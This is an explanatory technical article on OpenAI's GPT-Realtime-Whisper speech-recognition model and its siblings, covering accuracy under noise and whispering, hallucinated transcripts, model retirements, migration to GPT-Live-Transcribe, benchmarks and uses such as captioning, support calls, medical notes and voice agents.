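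### Accents, whispering and noise

OpenAI's entry in Microsoft's Azure catalogue describes the model as robust across "diverse accents" but gives no figures, and the outside tests provide little evidence. Mansoor and colleagues asked their English reader to switch between American, South Asian, British and Irish accents. Messages in a mostly South Asian accent had about the same error rate as the rest. But one person putting on accents is a weak test, and the reader had recorded most of the South Asian-accented messages with a fan running, so the researchers could not separate the effects of accent and recording conditions.

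The Spanish results don't settle the question either. The error rate was 3.9% for Latin American Spanish, 7.3% for Puerto Rican Spanish and 7.9% for Spanish from Spain, but each set of recordings came from a different collection, and the speakers from Spain were addressing the European Parliament. A company whose callers have a particular accent would need to test the model on recordings of those callers.

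The evidence on whispering is stronger. Mansoor and colleagues also used recordings of 107 people, mostly native speakers of American English, reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. GPT-Realtime-Whisper's error rate was 1.2% for normal speech and 2.1% for whispering. The error rate of Zoom's transcription service rose from 0.9% to 25.0%, mostly because it left words out. The passage is well known and may have been in some systems' training data, so the very low error rates may be lower than they would be on unfamiliar text, but GPT-Realtime-Whisper clearly handles whispering well.

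Background speech is a serious weakness. For this test, the researchers used 100 sentences from audiobooks, first as clean recordings and then as recorded by a distant microphone in a room.

| Recording | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Zoom Scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Distant microphone, quiet room | 8.8% | 7.7% |
| Distant microphone, television on | 41.2% | 10.3% |
| Distant microphone, several people talking | 93.6% | 38.7% |

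Of the eleven systems, only Deepgram did worse than GPT-Realtime-Whisper with the television on or with other people talking. Nearly all the errors in the last row were missing words. Wrong words made up only 2.0 percentage points of the 93.6%, and the model added almost no extra words. In a noisy café, a user with a distant microphone might therefore see an almost empty screen instead of a garbled sentence. That makes the failure obvious, but it doesn't help a deaf person relying on captions. OpenAI says its newer models are more accurate with loud background noise, and GPT-Live-Transcribe did better here, with 29.0% errors with the television on and 85.1% with people talking.

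### Names, numbers and the word "not"

Suppose a nurse dictates an instruction and two systems transcribe it:

- Spoken: do not give the second dose of metoprolol before noon
- Transcript A: do not give a second dose of metoprolol before noon
- Transcript B: do give the second dose of metoprolol before noon

The instruction has ten words and each transcript has one error, so both have a word error rate of 10%. Transcript A changes "the" to "a", which is harmless, but Transcript B leaves out "not", so the next nurse may give a dose too early. Replacing "metoprolol", a heart drug, with "metoclopramide", a nausea drug, would also count as one error.

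OpenAI has not published error rates for negations or drug names, and neither outside test has separate figures for them. Mansoor and colleagues measured accuracy on names of people, companies, products and places. GPT-Realtime-Whisper transcribed 90.7% of the words in names correctly, compared with 95.6% of other words, so a word in a name was about twice as likely to be wrong. The test included only 183 words in names, and after the researchers corrected for the number of systems they compared, the difference could have been due to chance.

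Names made up only 1.7% of the words in these messages, so the overall error rate barely reflects them. If the model had got every name wrong, its word error rate would have risen by only about 1.5 percentage points.

The scripts also contained 276 numbers written in digits. GPT-Realtime-Whisper wrote 65% of them in digits and 31% in words, such as "seven" for "7". It misheard or missed the remaining 4%, or about 11 numbers. A program that searches the transcript for digits would miss the numbers written in words unless it first converted them to digits.

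Order codes and email addresses are harder to transcribe because every character has to be right. Vals AI's *VoiceCodeBench* (2026) tests this with 300 recordings of workplace speech, each containing about five important values. Vals AI did not test GPT-Realtime-Whisper, but its results show that models with the same share of correct words can differ widely on such values. Voxtral Mini Transcribe 2 and AssemblyAI's Universal-3.5 Pro both got 94.5% of words right, but Voxtral got every important value right in 53.0% of the recordings and AssemblyAI's model in 30.3%.

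Much of this gap comes from small differences adding up. Voxtral recovered 87.0% of the individual values and AssemblyAI's model 77.1%. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all the values in an average recording right would be

0.870^4.94 ≈ 50% for Voxtral

0.771^4.94 ≈ 28% for AssemblyAI's model

which is close to what Vals AI measured. The type of value matters as well. On average, the models in the test recovered 98% to 99% of dates and plain numbers, but only 62% of email addresses and 46% of web addresses. In one example, GPT-4o wrote the serial number "SN-K8R-2001" as "SN-KHR-2001". A reader would probably not notice, but a warehouse program would look up the wrong item or find nothing.

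OpenAI's *Transcription* advises developers to track the errors that matter to their application, such as wrong drug names in healthcare and wrong order numbers in customer support. A tester lists the important values in each recording and counts how many are exactly right in the transcript. The sample has to be fairly large. If a clinic tests 100 spoken drug names and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would get all 100 right about one time in twenty (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%).

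Since GPT-Realtime-Whisper takes no prompt, a clinic can only check the transcript against a list of drug names afterwards, which won't catch a mistake that produces another real drug name. OpenAI recommends evaluating names, numbers and medication names by hand even when a model accepts keywords.

### Invented text in the original Whisper

Invented text, unlike a missing word, gives the reader false information that may look normal. The best-known study of this problem, *Careless Whisper* (2024) by Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, tested the original Whisper on recordings of a comparison group and of people with aphasia, a disorder that makes it hard to produce or understand language.

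*Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) summarises results in which about 1% of transcriptions contained text with no basis in the audio. Roughly 38% of those cases, or about four in every 1,000 transcriptions, involved potentially harmful or misleading statements. Invented text was more common in recordings with long pauses or weak vocal activity, so people who speak haltingly face a greater risk.

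Later work focused on audio without speech, where any transcribed text is invented. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper repeatedly produced certain phrases when given various sounds. Whisper large-v3, a later version of the model, produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, often acknowledgements or phrases typical of subtitles.

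Whisper's internet training data is a likely explanation, since "Thank you for watching" is a common subtitle at the end of videos, where there may be only music. Barański and colleagues also found that the rate depends on the length of the recording, which suggests that the decoder's use of its own earlier output contributes.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the encoder's internal values, especially in the deeper layers, can be used to predict whether Whisper will invent text. Adjusting those values while the model ran cut the share of non-speech recordings that produced text from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3, but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech. The starting rate is more than twice the 40.3% that Barański and colleagues found for the same version of Whisper,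 so the choice of sounds strongly affects the result.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% in hallucinations on non-speech audio, with no loss of accuracy on speech. The method changes some of Whisper's attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention mechanism. Developers can apply such remedies to the original Whisper, which they can download, but not to GPT-Realtime-Whisper, which runs only on OpenAI's and Microsoft's servers.

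Other remedies work from outside the model. Barański and colleagues delete phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you", but this may also remove words the speaker really said. Developers can also use a language model to find the invented passages, but it would miss many. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), GPT-4o mini detected 62.6% of them and Gemini 2.0 Flash detected 35.7%.

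Voice activity detection can remove silent audio before the model receives it. Mansoor and colleagues tried this with `whisper-1`, which had produced text for all ten of their clips of silence and background noise, mostly "you" and "Thank you for watching." When they sent only segments with detected speech, the model produced no text for any of the ten clips. But the detector also misclassified some whispering as silence, and the error rate on whispered messages rose from 7.7% to 23.4%.

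### Invented text in GPT-Realtime-Whisper

Mansoor and colleagues gave GPT-Realtime-Whisper the same ten clips, without removing any audio, and it produced no text for any of them. They assume the model is OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper, but in their tests it behaved very differently from `whisper-1` on silence, in Hindi and when the language changed.

Ten clips are enough to show a large improvement over `whisper-1`, but not to show that the problem is gone. A model that invented text for a quarter of such clips would still have about a 6% chance of passing all ten (0.75¹⁰). The test also provides little evidence about invented sentences in the middle of real speech, which Koenecke and colleagues studied. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The number of insertions is a poor substitute because it includes small errors, such as an extra "the",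 and words the speaker said that were not in the script.

In the noise test, with several people talking in the background, GPT-Realtime-Whisper left out more than nine words in ten and added almost none. If it generally writes nothing when speech is unclear, it will invent less text than the original Whisper but also miss more of what people say.

An application that uses GPT-Realtime-Whisper has little reason to filter out silence before sending audio. If it uses a voice activity detector only to time its commits, whispered words will reach the model even when the detector misses them. Before relying on the model for medical or legal records, a developer should test recordings with long pauses and have someone compare the transcripts with the audio, because an invented sentence can be impossible to spot from the text alone.

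## OpenAI's other transcription models, earlier and later

OpenAI's API has seven transcription models in December 2026, including GPT-Realtime-Whisper. Four of them will shut down on 26 February 2027. The original Whisper is an eighth option because it is open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model and run it on their own computer.

### The models compared

| Model | Audio it takes | When text appears | Hints it accepts | Extras | Status in December 2026 |
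|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper (downloaded) | Recordings | After each window of up to 30 seconds | Preceding text | Timestamps, translation into English | Unaffected by API shutdowns |
| `whisper-1` | Recordings, or committed turns | All at once, after the file or turn | Short prompt, one language | Word timestamps, subtitle files, translation into English | Shuts down 26 February 2027 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe and its mini version | Recordings, or committed turns | In pieces, after the file or turn | Prompt, one language | No timestamps or speaker labels | Shut down 26 February 2027 |
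| GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize | Recordings | In pieces, after the file | No prompt | Speaker labels with start and end times | Shuts down 26 February 2027 |
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Live audio | During speech | One language | Delay setting | Available, but not recommended for new products |
| GPT-Transcribe | Recordings, or committed turns | In pieces, after the file or turn | Prompt, keywords, several languages | Names the languages it detects | Recommended for recordings |
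| GPT-Live-Transcribe | Live audio | During speech | Prompt, keywords, several languages | Delay setting | Recommended for live audio |

The hosted `whisper-1` lets developers use Whisper without running it on their own graphics processors. It is the oldest of the seven API models but has the widest choice of output formats. According to OpenAI's *Speech to text*, it can return SRT and VTT subtitle files, which pair each caption with the times it should appear. GPT-4o Transcribe and its mini version, both from 2025, return only plain text or JSON, without caption times.

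According to OpenAI, prompts in live sessions are keyword lists for `whisper-1` and free text for GPT-4o Transcribe. The older model, `whisper-1`, also limits a prompt to 224 tokens, so a shop with thousands of product names could include only a small part of its catalogue.

GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize labels who is speaking. Developers can supply clips, each 2 to 10 seconds long, of up to four known speakers so that the transcript shows their names. According to OpenAI's file-transcription guide, the model assigns a speaker only when it finalises a segment. If the shop manager phones a warehouse clerk, the words "Please send fifteen boxes" can therefore appear before the manager's speaker label.

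Downloading Whisper gives a developer more control, but accuracy depends on how the developer runs it. Artificial Analysis tested Whisper Large v3 on three hosting companies' servers and measured word error rates of 4.1% at fal.ai, 4.5% at Together AI and 10.1% at Replicate. The companies presumably started from the same published model, so the gap probably comes from how each one splits and processes the audio.

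### Text that streams from finished audio

Four of the seven API models return text in pieces, but only after receiving a complete file or turn. This is easy to mistake for live transcription. If a developer uploads a ten-minute recording to GPT-Transcribe with streaming turned on, the model needs about nine seconds at the speed Artificial Analysis measured in November, 63.6 times faster than speech. The words appear one after another during that time, much as live captions do, but this method could not caption a meeting still in progress because the recording has to be finished before it is uploaded.

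`whisper-1` does not stream the text of a file at all. It returns the whole transcript at the end.

A live connection can cause the same confusion, because GPT-Transcribe waits for a commit even when it receives microphone audio through the Realtime API.

OpenAI's migration guide also lists the opposite mistake, in which some developers conclude that GPT-Transcribe can't stream because it waits for a commit. The model does stream its output, but only after the commit. Because "streaming" can describe either behavior, a developer choosing a model needs to know whether text must appear before the speaker finishes.

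Waiting for a commit can suit a person dictating short messages, who may prefer a more accurate transcript half a second after each message to rough text during it. In a live session, GPT-Transcribe also automatically uses earlier turns as context and reports which languages it detected. If it cannot identify a language reliably, it returns an empty list, which an application should not treat as an error or as silence. OpenAI supports GPT-Transcribe in live sessions only over a WebSocket, so a web page that sends audio through WebRTC would need a different connection.

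File transcription has a size limit of 25 MB. Uncompressed audio at the Realtime API's usual 48,000 bytes per second reaches that limit in

25,000,000 / 48,000 ≈ 521 seconds

or a little under nine minutes. A developer with a longer recording can compress it or split it. OpenAI advises against splitting in the middle of a sentence, because the model then loses context.

### Live transcription before May 2026

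Before GPT-Realtime-Whisper, developers could get transcripts in the Realtime API, but usually one turn at a time. By default, the API used voice activity detection to determine when to commit the audio, and OpenAI stated in its 2025 guide that transcription began at that point. A caption therefore appeared after the speaker paused.

Developers who wanted text sooner could commit audio more often, but a commit in the middle of "fifteen" would have left the model to transcribe only "Please send fif".

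Voice agents had a second problem. A speech-to-speech model answered the caller while a separate model wrote the transcript, and the two could disagree. OpenAI (2025) gives an example where the transcript read "I had otoo accident" but the agent correctly replied about an auto accident. A company that searched its transcripts for accident claims might miss that call. OpenAI suggested that developers ask the speech-to-speech model to write the transcript too, because that model was better at following instructions.

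GPT-Realtime-Whisper sends text before the audio is committed, so transcription no longer has to wait for a pause in speech. Like its predecessors, it is separate from the agent's model, so its transcript can still differ from the agent's interpretation of the audio.

In its June 2026 guide, OpenAI called the new model "not a blanket replacement for every transcription model". It recommended GPT-4o Transcribe when accuracy mattered more than live text, the mini version when cost mattered most, and `whisper-1` for products already built on Whisper. A podcast publisher with finished episodes, for instance, would have gained nothing from live deltas and would have lost the subtitle files.

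### What GPT-Live-Transcribe adds

GPT-Live-Transcribe does the same job as GPT-Realtime-Whisper but lets the developer tell it what to expect. It accepts three kinds of hint:

- `prompt` is free text about the setting, such as "Shop managers phoning in stock orders."
- `keywords` is a list of words that speakers may use, such as product codes or the names of medicines.
- `languages` is a list of the languages they may speak. GPT-Realtime-Whisper accepts only one.

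The application can change these hints during a session. For example, once the manager has given the shop's name, the application could load a list of the products that shop normally orders.

It is less clear whether GPT-Live-Transcribe also uses earlier turns in the conversation. In its announcement, OpenAI lists them among the kinds of context that can improve live transcription, but its current guides describe their automatic use only for GPT-Transcribe. It is therefore safer for developers using GPT-Live-Transcribe to put important information in the prompt than to rely on earlier turns.

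The successor still has no word timestamps or speaker labels, and it does not report which languages it detected. It also returns no confidence scores, which OpenAI's documentation had described as possible for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. An application that highlights uncertain words would need another way to find them.

Even without hints, GPT-Live-Transcribe does well on details that have to be exact. In August 2026 it came first of 17 models on VoiceCodeBench, Vals AI's test of workplace speech. It got every important value right in 67.7% of the recordings, compared with 59.7% for GPT-4o Transcribe. It also got 78.5% of email addresses and 76.0% of computer commands right, compared with 66.2% and 46.0% for GPT-4o Transcribe. GPT-4o Transcribe got more of the words right overall, 96.0% against 94.1%, so its advantage was in words that mattered less to the test.

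Its first text appeared an average of 2.52 seconds after the start of the audio, slower than eight of the ten other models with a measured time.

### How much context helps

OpenAI measured how much a prompt helps with a new test, the Context Aware Automatic Speech Recognition benchmark. IT之家 reports GPT-Transcribe's result, and OpenAI's announcement gives the live model's.

| Semantic accuracy | Without context | With free-text context |
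|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 38.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-Transcribe | 41.6% | 45.2% |

The announcement does not define semantic accuracy. The name suggests the test checks whether a transcript keeps the speaker's meaning, so a wrong "the" would probably count less than a wrong product name.

Adding a sentence or two of context raised the live model's score by 6.1 percentage points, from 38.5% to 44.6%. That is a useful gain for so little text, but the model still failed more than half the time. The recordings were presumably chosen to be hard to understand without context, so scores on ordinary calls would probably be higher.

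The live model gained more than GPT-Transcribe, and the gap between them shrank from 3.1 points to 0.6. This may be because knowing the subject in advance helps more when a model writes before it has heard the whole sentence. OpenAI has not published an explanation or a score for GPT-Realtime-Whisper on this test. The figures cover only free-text context, so they do not show how much keywords help.

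Listing keywords can also cause errors, because the model may write a listed word that nobody said. If a clinic lists "metoprolol", a heart drug, and a doctor says "metoclopramide", a nausea drug, the model could write "metoprolol" instead, and the transcript would still look normal.

OpenAI tells developers to check for this, but its announcement gives no figure for how often it happens. A test needs some recordings without the listed words. If every recording contains "metoprolol", the test won't show whether the model also writes it when nobody says it. The clinic could transcribe the same recordings with and without the list, then check each keyword that appears only when the list is used. A short list of relevant words is also safer than a full catalogue, since the model could insert any listed word by mistake.

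### Moving from GPT-Realtime-Whisper to its successor

The change to the code is small. These are the transcription settings for a warehouse's order line, first with GPT-Realtime-Whisper:

```json
"transcription": {
  "language": "en",
  "delay": "low",
  "model": "gpt-realtime-whisper"
}
```

and then with GPT-Live-Transcribe:

```json
"transcription": {
  "languages": ["en", "pl"],
  "delay": "low",
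  "keywords": ["Harlow depot", "PX-40"],
  "prompt": "Shop managers phoning in stock orders.",
  "model": "gpt-live-transcribe"
}
```

The developer changes the model name and replaces `language` with `languages`, even for a single language. Sending both fields is an error. The prompt and keywords are optional. Here, "pl" indicates that some managers may speak Polish.

The rest of the session stays the same, including the connection, the manual commits and the names of the events.

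Each keyword must fit on a single line and can't contain the characters < or >. If one keyword breaks either rule, the API rejects the whole settings update, which can break a session that worked before. A program that takes its keywords from a product database should therefore check them first, because a single name such as "Box <small>" would cause the failure.

OpenAI recommends running the same recordings through the old model, the new model without hints, and the new model with hints. If only the third run does better, the improvement comes from the hints. The delay level should stay the same in all three. OpenAI's before-and-after example sets the delay to `low` for the new model but leaves it out for the old one, so a developer who copied both would change the delay setting along with the model.

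OpenAI measured fewer errors for the newer GPT-Live-Transcribe than for GPT-Realtime-Whisper, but Tu and colleagues measured more errors in conversations. Upgrading could therefore make transcripts worse for a company whose callers talk over each other. Keeping the model name and hints in a configuration file would let the company switch back quickly while the older model is still available.

The two models' usage limits look different but may be the same. The page for GPT-Realtime-Whisper gives minutes of audio per minute, while OpenAI's *GPT-Live-Transcribe* gives tokens per minute. These are the limits for the five usage tiers that OpenAI had before October:

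| Tier | GPT-Realtime-Whisper, minutes of audio | GPT-Live-Transcribe, tokens | Tokens divided by minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60,000 | 600 |
| 2 | 350 | 210,000 | 600 |
| 3 | 650 | 390,000 | 600 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 600,000 | 600 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 780,000 | 600 |

The ratio is the same in every tier, which suggests that OpenAI counts a minute of audio as 600 tokens, the rate implied by the price of its first Realtime model.

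### GPT-Transcribe and its rivals

GPT-Transcribe is more accurate than OpenAI's earlier models for recordings, but many competitors are more accurate in English. These are some results from Artificial Analysis's file benchmark in late November 2026. Speed is the number of seconds of audio the service transcribes per second.

| Model | Word error rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview | 1.7% | 20.0 |
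| ElevenLabs Scribe v3 | 1.9% | 55.9 |
| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 | 2.0% | 341.6 |
| Mistral Voxtral Small Transcribe 3 | 2.1% | 48.5 |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 2.6% | 102.5 |
| GPT-Transcribe | 3.3% | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 4.0% | 41.3 |
| `whisper-1` | 4.1% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | 4.5% | 71.9 |

Of the 68 entries, 23 had a lower error rate than GPT-Transcribe, though some companies have several entries. The leaders made roughly half as many errors as GPT-Transcribe. At these speeds, Microsoft's model would transcribe an hour of audio in about 11 seconds, while GPT-Transcribe would take about 57.

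When GPT-Transcribe came out in July, The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor but can't catch ElevenLabs* ranked it behind models from ElevenLabs, Google and Mistral. ElevenLabs's Scribe v2 led with an error rate of 2.3%. ElevenLabs and Mistral have since released newer versions of their models.

The benchmark covers only English, so it misses much of the improvement over `whisper-1`. GPT-Transcribe made about 20% fewer errors than `whisper-1` on this benchmark, but about 52% fewer in OpenAI's test on 22 languages. The earlier GPT-4o Transcribe was barely more accurate than `whisper-1` in English, so a company that works only in English had little accuracy to gain by upgrading to it.

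GPT-Realtime-Whisper is not in this ranking because it takes live audio. Its 5.1% error rate comes from Artificial Analysis's separate streaming test, so the difference between 5.1% and 3.3% isn't a precise measure of how much less accurate live transcription is.

### Which models are shutting down

OpenAI will shut down `whisper-1` and the GPT-4o Transcribe family on 26 February 2027, according to Digital Matters' *Transcription Model Retirement Dates for Captioning* (2026) and OpenAI's list of deprecations as of 18 November. The separate service that translates recordings into English ends on the same day. OpenAI announced the models' shutdown on 26 August and recommends GPT-Transcribe or GPT-Live-Transcribe as the replacement.

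An older version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe, dated March 2025, shuts down earlier, on 20 January. OpenAI lists the December 2025 version as the recommended replacement, but that version shuts down on 26 February. A developer who waited until 20 January to switch would have to switch again 37 days later, so it makes more sense to go straight to GPT-Transcribe.

Some features have no replacement among OpenAI's newer transcription models. In its July migration guide, OpenAI told developers to keep `whisper-1` if they needed subtitle files, but four weeks later it announced that model's retirement. On 1 December, OpenAI's file-transcription guide still used the retiring models for subtitles, word timestamps and speaker labels. Unless OpenAI adds these features by February, developers who need them will have to use another company's service or, for subtitles and timestamps, run the downloadable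 Whisper themselves.

Microsoft sets its own retirement dates for Azure. According to Digital Matters, Azure's Whisper model retires on 15 December 2026, more than two months before OpenAI's. The speaker-labelling model stays until 15 April 2027, and the December 2025 version of GPT-4o mini Transcribe until 15 June. These dates come from Microsoft's September schedule. Once a model is retired, requests to it return an error.

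OpenAI has not announced a shutdown date for GPT-Realtime-Whisper. The model is not on OpenAI's November list, and OpenAI says in its transcription overview that existing products can still use it. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" only once it has announced the model's retirement, so GPT-Realtime-Whisper is still active.

The price tracker CloudPrice nevertheless marked GPT-Realtime-Whisper "Deprecating" in early November. It left the date blank, and another table on the same page marked the model "Current". The tracker also listed GPT-4.1 mini as "Available" three weeks after OpenAI had announced that model's retirement. The "Deprecating" label is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI plans to retire GPT-Realtime-Whisper, although retirement would be unsurprising now that OpenAI recommends the successor.

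OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months' notice for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Three months is the safer assumption, because on 14 October OpenAI gave only that much notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini, neither of which looks like a specialised variant. If OpenAI announced GPT-Realtime-Whisper's retirement in mid-December 2026, the model could be gone by mid-March 2027.

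OpenAI emails customers who are using a model when it announces its retirement. A program can also request the model's details from the API and check for a `shutdown_date` field.

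## Intended uses and what they cost

At launch, OpenAI suggested using GPT-Realtime-Whisper for captions, notes taken during conversations, voice agents, and faster follow-up after calls in fields such as customer support and healthcare. All of these can use live text, but a caption reader and a doctor need different things from it.

### Live captions

Captions need to appear quickly and change as little as possible afterwards. Engineers at the software company Salesforce, who adapted the original Whisper for live transcription, consider captions ineffective if they are delayed by more than one second. But television viewers have long put up with slower captions. *Measuring Live Subtitling Quality*, by the British regulator Ofcom, found that live subtitles in the mid-2010s were typically delayed by more than five seconds, although Ofcom's guidelines recommended no more than three.

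The acceptable delay probably depends on whether the viewer has to respond. If a lecturer asks a question and a student answers three seconds later, a deaf student whose captions run five seconds behind sees the question after it has been answered. With a one-second delay, the deaf student has time to raise a hand. Someone watching a news bulletin at home loses much less from a five-second delay.

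A classroom needs one of the faster delay levels, such as `low`. A broadcaster that already delays its video by several seconds could use a slower level and still keep the captions in sync with the speaker.

Corrections distract viewers, especially if they have already read the line. When the final transcript arrives, the application can replace only the words that differ and leave alone any line that is about to scroll away. It can save the corrected version for people who read the transcript later.

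Captioning suits the model better than the other uses do, because viewers need the text during the event and can often correct a wrong word from context. The audio should come from the speaker's own microphone, since the model drops many words when other people are talking nearby.

### Meeting notes

Meeting notes must be accurate and usually have to show who said what. If a transcript contains "I'll send the contract by Friday" with no name beside it, a program that writes the summary can't assign the task. GPT-Realtime-Whisper has no speaker labels, so it suits video calls, where each person has a separate audio track, better than a single microphone on a conference table. The model also made many errors on recorded meetings in Microsoft's tests.

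Few people read meeting notes during the meeting, but live notes help someone who joins 20 minutes late, or a chair who wants a list of open questions before closing. If the notes go out the next morning, an application can wait for the full recording and use a file-transcription model, which costs less.

A product can also do both, showing live text during the meeting and transcribing the recording again afterwards for the permanent notes. With OpenAI's models, the second transcript would still lack speaker labels after February 2027.

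### Support calls

A support call often depends on a name or an order number. GPT-Realtime-Whisper doesn't accept a list of expected words, so corrections have to come afterwards. For recordings, OpenAI describes giving a text model the transcript and the correct spellings of a company's product names. An application could do the same with each final transcript from a live call.

This works for misspelled names but can introduce errors into numbers and codes. If the caller says "PX-14" and the list contains only "PX-40", the text model may replace the correct code with "PX-40". OpenAI advises developers to compare such corrections with the original audio.

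A better check is to compare the transcript with the company's own records. If the transcript has order 4417 but the caller's account contains only order 4470, the program can ask the caller to repeat the number before it cancels anything.

Live text is useful if someone acts on it during the call. A human adviser could see the caller's earlier answers on screen, or a supervisor could notice that a call is going badly and join it. Microsoft also suggests the model for compliance and quality review. Reviewers who read the transcripts the next day gain nothing from live text and could use file transcription at about a quarter of the price.

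For a new support product, GPT-Live-Transcribe is the more natural choice among OpenAI's models because it accepts keywords and costs the same.

### Medical notes

OpenAI's launch post mentions healthcare only as a field where live transcription could speed up follow-up work. Booking a scan after a phone call would fit that description, and a clerk could easily correct a mistake. A mistake in a clinical note is much riskier, because another doctor may rely on the note when prescribing.

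Even a small error rate causes regular mistakes. Suppose a note contains three drug names and three doses, and the model gets each of these six details right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all six are right is

0.99⁶ ≈ 94%

About one note in 17 would contain a wrong drug or dose, so a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get more than one such note a day. At 99.9% accuracy, the doctor would get one about every eight working days.

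Without published results for drug names or doses, a clinic can't assume the model is accurate on either. A doctor would have to check every note against memory or the recording soon after the consultation.

The doctor normally signs the note after the patient has left, so there is little reason to accept the limits of live transcription. A file-transcription model that accepts keywords is a better fit, and the doctor would still do the same check.

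### Two ways to build a voice agent

A chained voice agent uses a transcription model to turn the caller's speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a speech generator to read the reply aloud. GPT-Realtime-Whisper can serve as the transcription model.

A speech-to-speech agent uses one model, such as GPT-Realtime-2, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper can run beside it to produce a written record.

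The chain gives a company more control. OpenAI's *Voice agents* recommends it to developers who want to inspect or change the text between stages, or replace one stage without changing the others. A bank could check a proposed answer against its rules before the caller hears it. With a speech-to-speech model, the answer may already be playing when the check finishes.

That control adds delay, and people leave very short gaps between turns in conversation. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues timed answers to yes-or-no questions in ten languages (*Universals and Cultural Variation in Turn-Taking in Conversation*, 2009) and found an average gap of about 0.2 seconds. Averages ranged from almost zero in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish.

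Suppose a chained agent waits for 0.5 seconds of silence, takes another 0.5 seconds to get the final transcript, and takes 0.6 seconds to start its spoken reply. The caller hears nothing for 1.6 seconds, eight times the average gap between speakers in human conversation, and may start talking again just as the agent begins.

A chain also loses anything that isn't in the words. "That's fine" can mean agreement or irritation, and a plain transcript looks the same in both cases.

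OpenAI now sells a third design, GPT-Live-1, introduced in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The model can listen and speak at the same time and passes harder questions to a separate text model. OpenAI argues that each handoff in a chain adds delay and another chance to lose context. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this argument, but a chain does add delay, since every stage takes some time.

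GPT-Live-1 also transcribes the caller itself, so a company that adopts it may not need GPT-Realtime-Whisper, either to provide the agent's input or to produce the written record.

### When the record and the agent disagree

In a chain, the language model works from the transcript, so the transcript shows exactly what the agent acted on, including any mistakes. With a speech-to-speech agent, either the agent or the separate transcription model can get the caller's words wrong, so the transcript may not match what the agent acted on.

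Suppose the shop manager asks for fifteen boxes:

| Design | Transcript | Agent orders | Reviewer's likely conclusion from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | fifty | 50 | The manager asked for 50 |
| Speech-to-speech | fifty | 15 | The agent ordered too few |
| Speech-to-speech | fifteen | 50 | The agent ordered too many |

Only the last conclusion is correct. In the chain, the transcript and the order agree because the order came from the transcript, so the error can't be detected without the audio. In the second case, the reviewer blames the agent even though it did its job.

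A company could check for such disagreements with a program that compares the quantity in each order with the numbers in the transcript and sends mismatches to someone who can listen to the recording. The program would catch many errors before the boxes leave the warehouse, but it would miss cases where both models make the same mistake.

OpenAI's remedy for the "otoo accident" transcript, described in *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025), was to have the speech-to-speech model also transcribe the user's audio. The guide predates GPT-Realtime-Whisper and compares the method with GPT-4o Transcribe.

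When the caller finishes a turn, the agent answers as usual. The application sends a second request over the same connection, asking the model to transcribe that turn word for word. The application marks this request as outside the conversation, which is why OpenAI calls the method "out-of-band" transcription. The model returns the text without changing the conversation's history.

The speech-to-speech model can use earlier turns to resolve unclear words. If a caller spells out "Siobhan" at the start of the call, the model will probably spell the name correctly ten minutes later. OpenAI's sample prompt describes the usual pattern of a policy number but tells the model not to add missing characters, so that the record matches what the caller said.

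This should reduce mismatches but can't rule them out, because the model processes the audio a second time under different instructions and could interpret a word differently. A company that needs evidence of what the agent acted on should also save the agent's actions, such as the order it placed.

The extra request costs more as well. In OpenAI's examples, out-of-band transcription cost 3 to 5 times as much as GPT-4o Transcribe when the model received only the latest turn, and 16 to 22 times as much when it received the whole conversation. GPT-4o Transcribe costs about $0.006 a minute, which allows a rough comparison with GPT-Realtime-Whisper:

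| Way of making the record | Cost per minute | Cost of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-Whisper | $0.017 | $510 |
| Out-of-band, latest turn only | $0.018 to $0.030 | $540 to $900 |
| Out-of-band, whole conversation | $0.096 to $0.132 | $2,880 to $3,960 |

The costs in the first two rows are closer than OpenAI's multiples suggest, because GPT-Realtime-Whisper costs nearly three times as much as GPT-4o Transcribe. The figures depend on call length and on how much earlier audio OpenAI can bill at its lower cached rate, so a company would need to measure its own costs.

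Out-of-band transcripts also arrive only after the caller finishes a turn. An insurer that wants an accurate claim file can accept the delay, and might pay for the extra request only on turns that contain a name or policy number. A supervisor who follows calls live would still want GPT-Realtime-Whisper or its successor.

### Documented deployments

Few organisations have described using GPT-Realtime-Whisper in a product. OpenAI's launch post names several customers, including Zillow, Deutsche Telekom and Vimeo, but all in connection with voice agents or translation, not this model.

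The clearest example is 8x8 (2026), a business communications company. A week after the launch, it announced that every voice session in AI Studio, its tool for building voice agents, would use "Realtime-Whisper" by default. The transcripts appear in the call log and on human advisers' screens during calls. At the time, AI Studio was open only to early customers.

8x8 chose the model for real calls and promised more accurate transcripts. It published no error rates and did not name the model it had used before, so the announcement doesn't show how well the new one worked.

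8x8 introduced the model together with GPT-Realtime-2, so the mismatch described above can occur with its agents. 8x8 also expects the transcripts to help agents continue earlier conversations. If the transcript of Monday's call has "fifty" where the customer said "fifteen", Tuesday's agent could start from the wrong number even if Monday's agent understood it correctly.

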